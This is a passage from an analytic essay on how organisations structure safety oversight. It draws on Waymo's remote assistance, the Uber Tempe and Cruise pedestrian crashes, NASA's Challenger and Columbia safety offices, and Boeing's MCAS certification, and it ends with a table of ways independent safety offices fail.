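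Waymo argues that the raw number of requests means little, because its cars resolve the vast majority themselves before an assistant replies, and that requests per mile have fallen as the software has improved. Both are good reasons to treat the figure with care, but they do not show how the company would cope with another surge. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that at a city hearing in March 2026, a Waymo manager said the company adjusts the supply of assistants to demand, but a colleague could not say how many extra staff it had hired for surges. Myrna Melgar, a member of the city's legislature, told KQED that Waymo's support was adequate "for the day-to-day" but not for disasters.

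### Blaming the person nearest the controls

After an accident, the easiest person to blame is often the operator who pressed the last button or failed to press it, even though they may have had little control over what happened. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this person a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

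One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. They made serious errors, but the automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and they had to take over at a confusing moment. The remote assistant who gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin was in a somewhat similar position.

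Defenders of personal responsibility reply that people pay more attention when they know they will have to answer for the result. The Berlin experiments on individual feedback support this, as does other research. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people made fewer errors with an automated aid when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability for other things, such as responding quickly, did not have the same benefit. Operators might therefore become more careless if a company removed all their responsibility.

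Accountability may keep an operator watching the screens, but it can't make a 3.4-second chain fit into two seconds or let one assistant answer 40 vans at once. A fair rule would hold operators responsible for how they use the time and information they have, and hold whoever set the workload responsible for the rest. Waymo measures its assistants on correctness and handling time, and its letter to Markey describes "instant decertification for mistakes", followed by retraining. Decertification and retraining may correct a careless assistant, but if a blurred image or a badly worded question caused the mistake, the next assistant will face the same problem.

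### Who should set the ratio?

The shift supervisor is a poor choice, despite knowing the control room best. Each extra assistant adds to the cost of every shift, while a dangerous queue may form only once a year. The supervisor therefore has a reason to keep adding vans until the average wait becomes uncomfortable, but that average is a poor guide to what would happen in a power cut. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this conflict when one person is responsible for both a measured task and an unmeasured one.

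The safety officer could set the maximum number of vans per operator and per assistant, using the control room's data and the supervisor's advice. The supervisor could add staff or run fewer vans, but would need the safety officer's agreement to exceed the limit. The limit should be lower in fog or when the software is new. It should also include a maximum wait, after which the supervisor must stop sending out vans and start bringing them back. This should be set in advance because a supervisor will be tempted during a surge to give the queue more time to clear.

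The robotaxi company Zoox describes a similar practice in its reply to Markey. It monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, will reduce the number of available vehicles, bring in more staff or transfer work to another centre. The reply does not specify the thresholds for these steps or who can override them, so it is unclear how well the practice would work when demand is high.

Regulators also have a role, because a company saves money by employing fewer remote assistants, while the resulting ambulance delays harm other people. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, the researcher who added waiting to the fan-out formula, argues that the outage showed a need to regulate remote assistance. Senator Edward J. Markey's office has asked the federal road-safety regulator to investigate, and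 he is preparing legislation. SFMTA wants companies to write emergency plans that grow with their fleets and to test those plans with public agencies.

A fixed legal ratio of vehicles to remote assistants would probably be a mistake. It could be too strict for software that rarely needs help and too lax for software that often does, and it would soon be out of date. A limit on waiting time is easier to justify because it concerns what happens on the street. California already has one for emergency services. KQED reports that the law that lets officials send vehicles away from an area also requires companies to let first responders reach a human by phone within 30 seconds. A regulator could set a similar limit for vehicles that are blocking traffic and require companies to show they can meet it in a drill where every vehicle in a district asks for help at once. In such a drill, the last van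 in the imagined fleet of 100 vans and two assistants would wait about 50 minutes.

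## What did the Uber and Cruise accidents show about safety roles?

The operator of the Uber test car in Tempe had a working brake and would have had enough time to use it if she had been watching the road. Uber's self-driving unit employed over 1,000 people at the time but had no safety department. Cruise, a driverless-taxi company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), did have safety staff when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street five and a half years later. The public records of both accidents are unusually detailed, which makes it possible to ask what a safety officer might have changed.

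### Uber's test fleet in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo was driving itself at about 45 mph when a woman pushed a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. The software's designers had also made no allowance for jaywalking.

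The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back the brakes for one second. Uber's engineers had added this pause because the car might otherwise brake hard for hazards that didn't exist. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but no alarm sounded until it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact. Even then, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not to make it less severe.

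Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars were likely to interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

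That left the operator as the main safeguard. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she was looking down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start reacting and still prevent the crash.

Uber's Tempe site had 40 cars, 254 operators and 16 supervisors. The self-driving unit had no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also managed safety, but had no experience in safety management. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet to make recording easier and reduced the crew to one person, which let it run more cars. The remaining operator sometimes had to look away from the road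 to use the tablet, and no longer had a colleague in the next seat who would notice them using a phone.

A camera in each car filmed the operator, but managers rarely reviewed the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules, and Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and had received an award for her performance in late 2017. The criteria were professionalism, collaboration and initiative, which could be judged without checking whether she watched the road.

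### The roles Uber was missing

Uber's staff already had most of the information they needed to spot these weaknesses. The table suggests who might have put it to use.

| Weakness | What people at Uber knew | Who might have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| The software made no allowance for jaywalkers | Operators met them routinely | A safety officer who talked to both operators and engineers |
| The brakes paused for a second without an alarm | Engineers had chosen to rely on the operator at that moment | An independent approver of software changes |
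| Volvo's emergency braking was off | Engineers knew about the radar conflict | Someone with the power to refuse a waiver, or to allow one only at lower speeds |
| One operator did the work of two | Managers had caught operators using phones | A safety officer whose agreement the company needed to reduce the crew |
| Managers rarely checked the video | The recordings existed | Supervisors with time to sample them, and an auditor to check that they did |

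Uber's trainers used motorised dummies on a closed course to prepare operators for jaywalkers, while its engineers were testing software that could not anticipate them. The fleet had driven the route of the crash about 50,000 times. A safety officer would have needed only regular contact with the trainers and the engineers to find this gap.

The decisions were also more dangerous together, like the two shortcuts on the *Forrestal*. Pausing automatic braking was easier to defend if an alert operator was watching, as was removing the second operator if the car could brake for itself. Someone who reviewed the decisions together might have objected to the combination even after accepting each one separately.

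It is less certain that a safety officer would have prevented the crash. The Information later reported that Robbie Miller, a manager in the self-driving unit, had emailed executives five days before the crash to warn that the cars were hitting things too often and that some operators lacked proper training. But Miller had no safety department to send the warning to, and a safety officer who worked for the head of operations might have had no more success.

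### Was the operator the cause?

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the car because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian, who crossed while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

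Critics argue that this puts too much blame on the operator. Uber gave one person a monitoring job that people do badly, took away her colleague and seldom checked on her, so someone was likely to stop watching eventually. They see her as a clear example of Elish's moral crumple zone. The NTSB's own analysis supports their argument, because the board described prolonged distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency". In an added statement, the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" and accused Uber's managers of complacency too, for dropping the second person when everything was going well.

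The board's ordering of the causes is defensible. The operator streamed a show throughout the trip, knowing that Uber banned phones, which is different from failing to notice a hazard after a long, dull shift. The NTSB also does not assign legal blame, and it addressed all six recommendations to organisations. Still, the contributing factors are more useful than the probable cause for anyone designing these roles. Uber had already caught 18 other operators breaking the same rule, so replacing this one would not have solved the problem.

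Only the operator faced criminal charges. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. In 2020 a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Nobody could spend more than four hours of a shift in that seat.

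Engineers removed the one-second pause and allowed the car to brake hard even when it could only soften a collision. They also changed the frequency of Uber's radars and agreed with Volvo which system would take priority, so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. They made these changes within nine months, which suggests that the original conflict justified delaying testing rather than testing with Volvo's emergency braking off.

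Uber also created a safety department under a new head with long experience in safety management. It moved operator training and operational safety out of the operations department and made both independent of the teams developing and testing the cars. Any employee could now report a concern and request that testing stop, but employees lacked stop authority because someone else could refuse the request.

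The NTSB thought these organisational changes might bring the most lasting benefit. Uber expected implementing a full safety management system to take until 2024, but it agreed in December 2020 to sell the unit to Aurora, so nobody found out how well the new department would withstand commercial pressure.

### What Cruise's staff knew overnight

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, knocking her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software classified the impact as a side collision, so the car pulled forward to get out of traffic and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

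Most of what is public about Cruise's response comes from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission. The firm reviewed over 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but no regulators. *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (Smith, 2024) points out that Cruise and GM were the firm's clients and that the report does not cover GM's internal discussions. The report also leaves out Cruise's safety processes. It is therefore much better evidence of who knew about the dragging than of how well Cruise's safety staff worked before the accident.

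Cruise's remote assistants in Arizona may have been the first to know about the collision. According to notes from Cruise's interviews, one saw the pedestrian land on the car's hood and heard bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel learned of these two only after Cruise had made mass layoffs, and neither gave it an interview. Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation never settled exactly what the remote team saw. It is also unclear whether anyone on the team could have intervened. Cruise's chief operating officer wrote the next morning that the car had moved before remote assistance connected, but Cruise later told regulators that remote assistance was connected at the time.

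A contractor at the scene in San Francisco soon found blood and skin two to three car lengths behind the car and took over 100 photos and videos. Someone told the contractor to bring the phone to a Cruise building instead of posting the pictures on the usual internal channel. The contractor believed this was to protect the woman's privacy, but it also delayed sharing the pictures, which colleagues uploaded at about 2:20 a.m.

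According to the software engineer Dan Luu's notes on the report, Cruise's incident team at first classified the accident as a minor collision. After the team raised the severity rating at about 11:30 p.m., more than 200 employees joined and left a virtual "war room". They soon concentrated on correcting news stories that blamed Cruise for the first collision. The full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but nobody received a notification until 6:28.

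Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, worked out what had happened from the remote-assistance data. At 3:45 a.m. he posted in a channel with 77 employees that the car had driven on for one or two car lengths, and he confirmed to a colleague that the pedestrian had probably been underneath. By 7 a.m., the incident had been discussed at a crisis meeting of more than 100 people and at a meeting of senior leaders.

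### Who decided what regulators heard

Lawyers and government-affairs staff led the briefings for regulators. They planned to play the 45-second video and answer questions. While they prepared to meet the federal road-safety regulator, a deputy general counsel called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". But nobody mentioned it in the meeting, and Wood's home internet connection kept interrupting the video. Much the same happened an hour later with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). That afternoon, San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials saw the video without interruptions. They asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath, and Cruise's staff said yes.

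Wood had alerted colleagues to the dragging and attended all these meetings, but waited for questions like everyone else. Quinn Emanuel blamed the arrangement more than it blamed the engineer, and said senior lawyers and government-affairs staff should have been responsible for disclosing the facts. It found "no captain of the ship", because different people attended different meetings and no senior leader made sure every regulator heard the same account.

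The written reports to the federal regulator had a similar weakness. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first one on 3 October. It needed approval from a deputy general counsel and the communications director, but not from the safety staff, and it omitted the dragging. The second report, a week later, also omitted it, because the paralegal found no updates in Cruise's incident database and had authority to file the report without further review. Cruise included the dragging in the third report, in November, after GM urged it to be more complete.

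Accounts differ on whether Cruise meant to hide the dragging. Quinn Emanuel did not find that anyone had meant to mislead regulators, and noted that Cruise sent the full video to the federal regulator on the afternoon of 3 October. Luu considers Cruise's conduct normal for a technology company, and probably more open than that of most large ones. But DMV officials did not believe that Cruise had shown them the full video, and some Cruise employees recalled colleagues being relieved that the officials had not noticed the dragging. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. That admission makes Quinn Emanuel's finding harder to accept, at least for the written reports.

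### Cruise's safety team asks about grounding the fleet

At 12:40 p.m. on 3 October, Cruise's safety and engineering teams presented their analysis of the dragging to senior leaders. They asked whether Cruise should ground the fleet until engineers had a quick fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided that the data did not justify grounding the fleet, given the cars' overall record. Vogt reportedly called the accident an "edge case", an extremely rare event.

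Vogt and West could point out that Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles and had never before injured a pedestrian. But that record was weak evidence about what a car would do with a person trapped underneath it, because that had hardly ever happened. The rest of the fleet was still running the same software as the car that had dragged someone. Vogt and West were also responsible for Cruise's growth, at a time when it wanted to expand in San Francisco.

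Cruise's cars kept running for another three weeks. On 24 October the DMV suspended the company's driverless permits, citing the car's behaviour and the failure to disclose it. Cruise paused driverless service in its other cities within days. It then recalled 950 vehicles for a software update that would have kept the car still after the collision.

Before the accident, Cruise had a vice president of safety and a safety management system, but no chief safety officer. Vogt resigned in November 2023, and much of the senior leadership left in December. Quinn Emanuel recommended a small regulatory team that would include safety staff and report to the chief executive, with board oversight. In February 2024 Cruise appointed Steve Kenner as its first chief safety officer. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise resumed driverless rides, so Cruise never had to make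 a decision like the one on 3 October under the new arrangement.

### Would Uber's remedy have helped Cruise?

Uber's new safety department would have addressed much of what went wrong in Tempe, where different teams knew about the jaywalkers, the phones and the braking pause, but nobody was responsible for considering them together. A similar department would probably have helped Cruise less after its accident. Cruise's staff worked out what had happened in just over six hours and told their leaders that morning. By lunchtime the safety team had rightly asked whether to pause operations, but it needed permission from the two executives who had the most to lose from a pause.

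In the imagined delivery company, the safety officer could have grounded the vans at 12:40, and they would have stayed in the depot until the officer agreed to a restart. The same authority at Cruise would have shifted the burden of proof to Vogt and West from the safety team, which had to convince them that the cars were unsafe.

Most of the evidence about Uber concerns decisions made before the crash, while most of the evidence about Cruise concerns the hours and weeks after the accident, which limits the comparison. Someone at Cruise had approved software that could pull a car forward with a person underneath, but the law firm did not investigate whether the safety staff had reviewed that design. It is therefore unclear whether they missed the danger or never had the chance to look for it.

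Cruise's written reports suggest a cheaper precaution for the delivery company. The safety officer could sign every accident report before it goes to a regulator, with the right to add facts that the lawyers and the communications department cannot remove.

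## Why do separate safety offices still fail?

Cruise's safety team could ask two executives to ground the fleet but could not ground it itself. NASA's safety office had much more formal standing. Its chief reported to the head of the agency and signed the certificate for every shuttle launch. Yet in January 2003 the office did almost nothing while engineers worried about damage to the space shuttle *Columbia*'s wing. At Boeing, the employees who checked the 737 MAX's design even used powers that belonged to the US government. Published investigations show where the checks failed at NASA and Boeing.

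### NASA's safety office after *Challenger*

After *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, a presidential commission found that NASA's safety system had been "silent". Safety staff had taken no part in critical discussions and had analysed trends poorly. The commission recommended a headquarters safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office but withheld that authority, as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) recounts. Each space flight centre kept its own safety organisation, which reported to the centre's director.

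Seventeen years later, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) expected to find a vigorous safety organisation but found another silent one. The shuttle programme paid for most of its own safety work, so its budget determined how much it could buy from a NASA centre. Congress's auditors had urged NASA in 1990 to fund safety staff centrally, but NASA never did. The programme's manager was responsible for the shuttle's overall safety but had only one person on the safety staff.

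At the Johnson Space Center, one division chief held four safety roles for the centre, the programme and headquarters. The chief ran a safety review for headquarters before each launch while also advising the programme under review. The board concluded that NASA was asking the chief to independently assess their own work.

The safety office also depended on the shuttle programme for its standing. Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who chaired the board, told the U.S. House of Representatives that funding and promotions all came from the programme, which had become so powerful that minority opinions were unwelcome. NASA had assured the board that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem", but the board found that people sometimes disregarded the safety "time outs" that staff called.

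### Who could waive a shuttle requirement?

NASA kept a list of 5,396 hazards from critical shuttle parts. In 4,222 cases, a failure would destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. About three-quarters of those (3,233) had waivers, and more than 36% of the waivers had gone ten years without a review.

The age of the waivers is more worrying than their number, because a part that seemed acceptable in 1990 might have behaved badly on a dozen flights since then. The number is less damning because NASA granted a waiver when it could not redesign or replace a part, and any spacecraft has many parts without a backup.

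The shuttle programme controlled the technical requirements, the waivers, the budget and the launch schedule. Gehman called this arrangement an "excellent system if one's goal is to know whom to blame". He told Congress that an office with all these powers could give up safety upgrades to launch on time if punctuality was its main goal.

### Three requests for pictures of the wing

About 82 seconds after *Columbia*'s launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Staff saw the strike on film the next day but could not see the damage, so they asked a shuttle manager to get pictures of the wing from the military.

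Meanwhile, engineers estimated the damage with a program called Crater. Tests had validated Crater for debris of up to 3 cubic inches, and this foam was about 400 times larger. Crater calculated a gouge deeper than the shuttle's protective tiles. The engineers assumed that the real damage would be less severe, partly because Crater had overestimated the damage in tests with small pieces. They knew how uncertain this assumption was, and on the sixth day of the flight they made two more requests for pictures. Rodney Rocha, who helped lead the team, asked a manager by email whether NASA could "petition (beg)" for outside help.

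The next morning, a manager who had received the original request asked the Defense Department to start planning. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, then asked several colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures. None of them did, and NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham never asked the engineers who were analysing the strike. They heard that they needed to show a "mandatory need", which most of them could not define. In effect, they had to prove that the wing was dangerously damaged before they could get pictures to check it.

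Ham refused partly because turning the shuttle for the pictures would have interrupted experiments, and because she believed nothing could be done about any damage. But nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know how good military pictures were. The investigators later had NASA study a rescue by another shuttle, *Atlantis*, and the study found it would have been difficult but feasible if managers had learned of the damage early enough. Ham was also due to help manage the next launch, which NASA's rules would have delayed if the foam was a serious unresolved problem.

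The safety office could have intervened on the seventh day, when a safety manager at headquarters discussed the pictures with a safety official in Houston and with Bryan O'Connor, NASA's most senior safety official. The official in Houston had heard that the strike was within NASA's past experience. O'Connor had asked for a hazard assessment after foam hit a booster the previous October, but he treated the pictures as the programme's decision and said he would leave the matter to shuttle management.

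Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)", but did not send it because he didn't want to jump the chain of command. On 24 January, so many engineers came to a briefing on the damage that some stood in the hallway. A manager then summarised their work for Ham's team in a few minutes and mentioned "a lot of uncertainty", but the discussion ended with agreement that the tiles might need repair after landing. The official minutes left out the foam. *Columbia* broke up on its way home on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

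### Taking the requirements away from the programme

An engineering margin is the gap between what a part is expected to withstand and what it can withstand. A programme that is running late can catch up by accepting a smaller margin. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that a programme should not have the power to reduce its own margins, and that adding safety inspectors would not solve the problem. Without their own engineers and data, inspectors could only approve the programme's analysis or argue against people who knew more.

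The board therefore recommended an independent technical authority that would own the shuttle's technical requirements, decide what counted as an anomaly, and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. The programme would still run the flights, but only the authority could waive a requirement. Headquarters would directly fund the authority, which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

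The model came largely from the US Navy. After the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963, the Navy set up a programme called SUBSAFE to prevent flooding. To adjust a SUBSAFE requirement, a manager needs approval from both the organisation that owns it and the one that verifies compliance. In the Navy's reactor programme, the engineers who own the requirements are responsible for safety, instead of leaving it to a separate office.

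NASA first gave the authority to individual experts, called *technical warrant holders*. Each was responsible for a system, such as the orbiter, or for an engineering discipline. They drew on central funds and did not report to programme managers. In 2006, under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, NASA started moving the authority into the engineering departments of its centres. These departments had the staff and knew the hardware, so responsibility was clearer. But engineers who work with a programme every day may come to share its outlook.

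In *The Role of Governance*, written while he was NASA's administrator, Griffin explains that the agency kept its programme and engineering chains of command separate until they met at the top. He expected the people running programmes to care about cost and schedule, and engineers to want perfection regardless of either. He argued that if one side controlled the other, either the project or the institution would suffer.

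The arrangement had a serious test before shuttle flight STS-121 in July 2006. The programme decided to launch, but the engineering and safety side appealed because foam might come off another part of the tank. The appeal reached Griffin, who let the launch go ahead, and the crew returned safely. Griffin considered the process a success, and it was an improvement on 2003 because the objection reached the top without being weakened. But the safe landing does not show that his decision was right. He was also responsible for the shuttle's schedule, so the conflict between schedule and safety had only moved to a higher level.

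NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describes a later version with three authorities, for engineering, safety and health, covering all space flight programmes. NASA has therefore kept the principle since the shuttle programme ended, although it no longer keeps the authority as far from the people doing the work as the board wanted.

### Boeing employees working for the regulator

The FAA has relied on manufacturers' own engineers for decades, because these engineers know the designs and the agency could not afford to hire enough people to replace them. Under *Organization Designation Authorization*, certain Boeing employees, called *unit members*, examine tests and analyses and decide on the FAA's behalf whether a design meets the rules. The FAA used to appoint such people individually and deal with them directly. From 2009 Boeing chose them, and they reported to Boeing managers. During the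 737 MAX's development, an FAA office of about 45 staff oversaw about 1,500 unit members.

Unit members who refused to approve something were therefore acting for the government, but Boeing paid their salaries. In a 2016 Boeing survey that a House of Representatives committee later made public, 39% of the unit members who replied had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The survey does not show how many gave in, but it gave Boeing evidence of the problem two years before the first crash.

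### How Boeing assessed the nose-down system

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which made its nose rise too easily in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. Originally, MCAS needed signals of both a steep angle to the oncoming air and a high acceleration to start. In 2016 Boeing extended it to slower flight, dropped the acceleration signal and let it move the tail about four times as far. After that, one faulty angle sensor could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

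Regulators require more protection against failures with worse consequences. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", which allowed the system to rely on a single sensor. Boeing based that rating on the assumption that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within about four seconds. It had tested pilots in a simulator, but the tests reproduced only the tail movement. The NTSB pointed out in 2019 that a failed sensor would also set off several other alarms, which could confuse the crew.

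Boeing already had a reason to doubt the four-second figure. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. The House committee found that some of the unit's members knew this, but nobody told the FAA. Many of the FAA's own engineers did not know how powerful MCAS had become, and the agency had left the final safety assessment to Boeing.

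Boeing also had a commercial reason to play down MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required pilots to train in a simulator, and a dangerous new system might have led the FAA to demand that training. Boeing got the FAA to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

Faulty sensor readings activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a fix. The agency reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. Two days after the second crash, the FAA still said it had "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". It grounded the MAX the next day, after most other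 countries had.

### What has changed at Boeing?

A 2020 law created an FAA expert panel to review delegation and safety culture at aircraft manufacturers (Forecast International, *ODA Review Panel Issues Report on Boeing's Safety Culture*, 2024). The panel made 27 findings and 53 recommendations in February 2024. It found a "disconnect" between senior managers and workers over safety, and employees who check aircraft doubted they could raise problems without retaliation (Koenig, 2024). Frequent changes to safety procedures had also confused staff.

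By then Boeing had moved the unit members under separate management. The panel thought this had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but found that managers could still affect unit members' salaries and the order in which they would be laid off. The FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) records that the agency agreed with all 53 recommendations, of which 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both. The Senate Commerce Committee called for a safety management system "with teeth", and in April 2024 the FAA made safety management systems compulsory for large aircraft manufacturers.

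In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee, trying to keep a delivery on schedule, had pressed a unit member to approve a 737 MAX that the member thought did not meet the standards. The member had evidently refused at first, and the FAA found out, both improvements on 2016. But the pressure came from outside the new management chain, so changing that chain could not prevent it.

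The same month, the FAA allowed Boeing to resume issuing the final safety certificates for some newly built aircraft, in alternate weeks with the agency's own inspectors. The FAA had taken that power away for the 737 MAX in 2019. Alternating lets the agency check whether Boeing's staff find fewer faults than its own inspectors do.

### How warning signs become normal

Neither NASA nor Boeing made one obviously reckless decision to ignore safety. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the booster seals that failed in 1986, describes how people can reach a dangerous position gradually. Hot gas was never supposed to damage the seals. When engineers found damage after the second shuttle flight, they analysed it and decided it was tolerable. Later damage seemed less alarming because the shuttle had survived the earlier damage, and the engineers came to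 accept more and more of it. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*.

In Vaughan's account, the people involved mostly followed NASA's procedures and believed they were being careful, whereas the usual story is that managers knowingly risked lives. If Vaughan is right, punishing rule-breakers would not have helped much, because each decision to accept damage went through the proper reviews.

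Much the same thing happened with foam. The original requirements did not allow debris from the tank to hit the shuttle, but foam came off on most flights, and over 22 years staff came to regard the damage as a repair job. In October 2002 a large piece dented a box on one of the boosters. NASA launched the next shuttle on the argument that foam had never endangered a flight. During *Columbia*'s last mission, Ham reread that argument and wrote to her boss that the "Rationale was lousy then and still is".

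Past success is weak evidence of safety. Suppose a fault destroys one shuttle in every 100 flights, a risk nobody would have knowingly accepted. The chance of surviving 87 flights in a row, the number NASA flew between the two accidents, would still be 0.99⁸⁷, or about 42%.

### Six ways a safety office stops working

The two cases suggest six mechanisms. The table lists signs that a company's board or auditor could look for before an accident.

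| Mechanism | Observable sign | A remedy tried |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence for resources | Operations can cut the checker's budget or affect their pay | NASA paid its warrant holders from central funds |
| Exclusion from decisions | The safety office learns of important choices after managers have made them | NASA gave technical authorities a route of appeal to the administrator |
| Filtered information | Senior managers receive conclusions without the uncertainties | Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical details of systems like MCAS to the FAA |
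| Capture by shared loyalties | Checkers repeat the programme's arguments and rarely disagree with it | Congress made the FAA approve new unit members individually |
| Gradual acceptance of warning signs | The same fault keeps returning, and reviewers reuse the last justification | NASA removed the foam ramp that had hit *Columbia* from later tanks |
| Reversal of the burden of proof | Staff need evidence to stop but not to continue | NASA inspected the heat shield in orbit on later flights |

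Independent funding would not have solved everything. O'Connor worked at headquarters, outside the shuttle programme, and still left the decision about the pictures to its managers. In Woods's terms, his office was more independent than the safety staff in Houston but not involved enough to make a difference. The safety representative on the foam team had the opposite problem, having been involved throughout but agreed with the team's analysis.

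Capture is the hardest mechanism to detect, because a checker who has come to think like the programme's staff looks much like one who has examined the evidence and agrees with them. The board worried about capture at the Kennedy Space Center, where quality inspectors belonged to the department that prepared shuttles for launch. A useful test is to show an outside engineer an old decision without revealing the outcome. If the engineer raises concerns that the checker never mentioned, the checker may have grown too close to the programme.

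The remedy for the burden of proof was probably the most effective, because it did not require anyone to be brave. After 2003, crews inspected the heat shield on every flight, so no engineer had to justify asking for pictures. The delivery company could similarly keep a van in the depot after any unexplained hard braking until someone had examined the data. That would delay some sound vans, and the company would have to decide in advance how many late parcels it could accept.

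### Would the same signs appear without an accident?

People who know an outcome tend to think it was more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this *hindsight bias* in 1975, when people who had been told the outcome of a historical event rated it as more likely than people who had not. During *Columbia*'s last flight, Ham's team was dealing with a leaking water separator, a jammed camera and a shuttle that was slightly too heavy for landing, as well as the foam strike that now looks like the only thing that mattered.

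The investigators knew about this problem, and Woods spoke to them about it. Documents written before the accidents are the best protection against it. Rocha's unsent email, the 2012 simulator result and Boeing's 2016 survey show that people had doubts before they knew the outcome. But investigators picked these documents from an enormous number, and nobody searches as hard through the emails from flights that landed safely. Some of those flights may have had equally worried engineers who turned out to be wrong.

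Caution can look foolish in hindsight too. In 2024 NASA sent Boeing's Starliner capsule home from the International Space Station without its two astronauts because engineers could not be sure its thrusters would work. The capsule landed safely, but that does not make the decision a mistake, since NASA had to judge the risk before it knew the result.

The lack of a comparison group is a bigger weakness. Suppose ten out of 1,000 companies have a serious accident, and nine of those ten had safety offices that depended on operations for money. If 60% of the other 990 companies had the same arrangement, companies with dependent safety offices would have had an accident rate of about 1.5%, compared with 0.25% for the rest. If 90% of the other companies had it, both groups would have had a rate of 1%, and the arrangement would not be associated with accidents. An investigator who studies only the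 ten accidents cannot tell which case is true.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared NASA with other organisations, but chose ones known for their success. One was the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks Air Force launches. About 2.9% of the rockets it reviewed failed, compared with 14.6% in the commercial sector. The two groups flew different rockets with different budgets, so the review may account for only part of the gap. The board also acknowledged that these organisations differed from NASA in size, complexity and mission.

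The Navy offers a better comparison, between its own record before and after SUBSAFE. It lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. Since SUBSAFE began, it has lost only one, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which had not been certified under the programme. Submarines also improved in other ways over those decades, but the change is large. In the Gujarat experiment, which tested dependence on resources, auditors reported far more honestly once factories stopped choosing and paying them. Nobody has tested the other five mechanisms in a comparable way.

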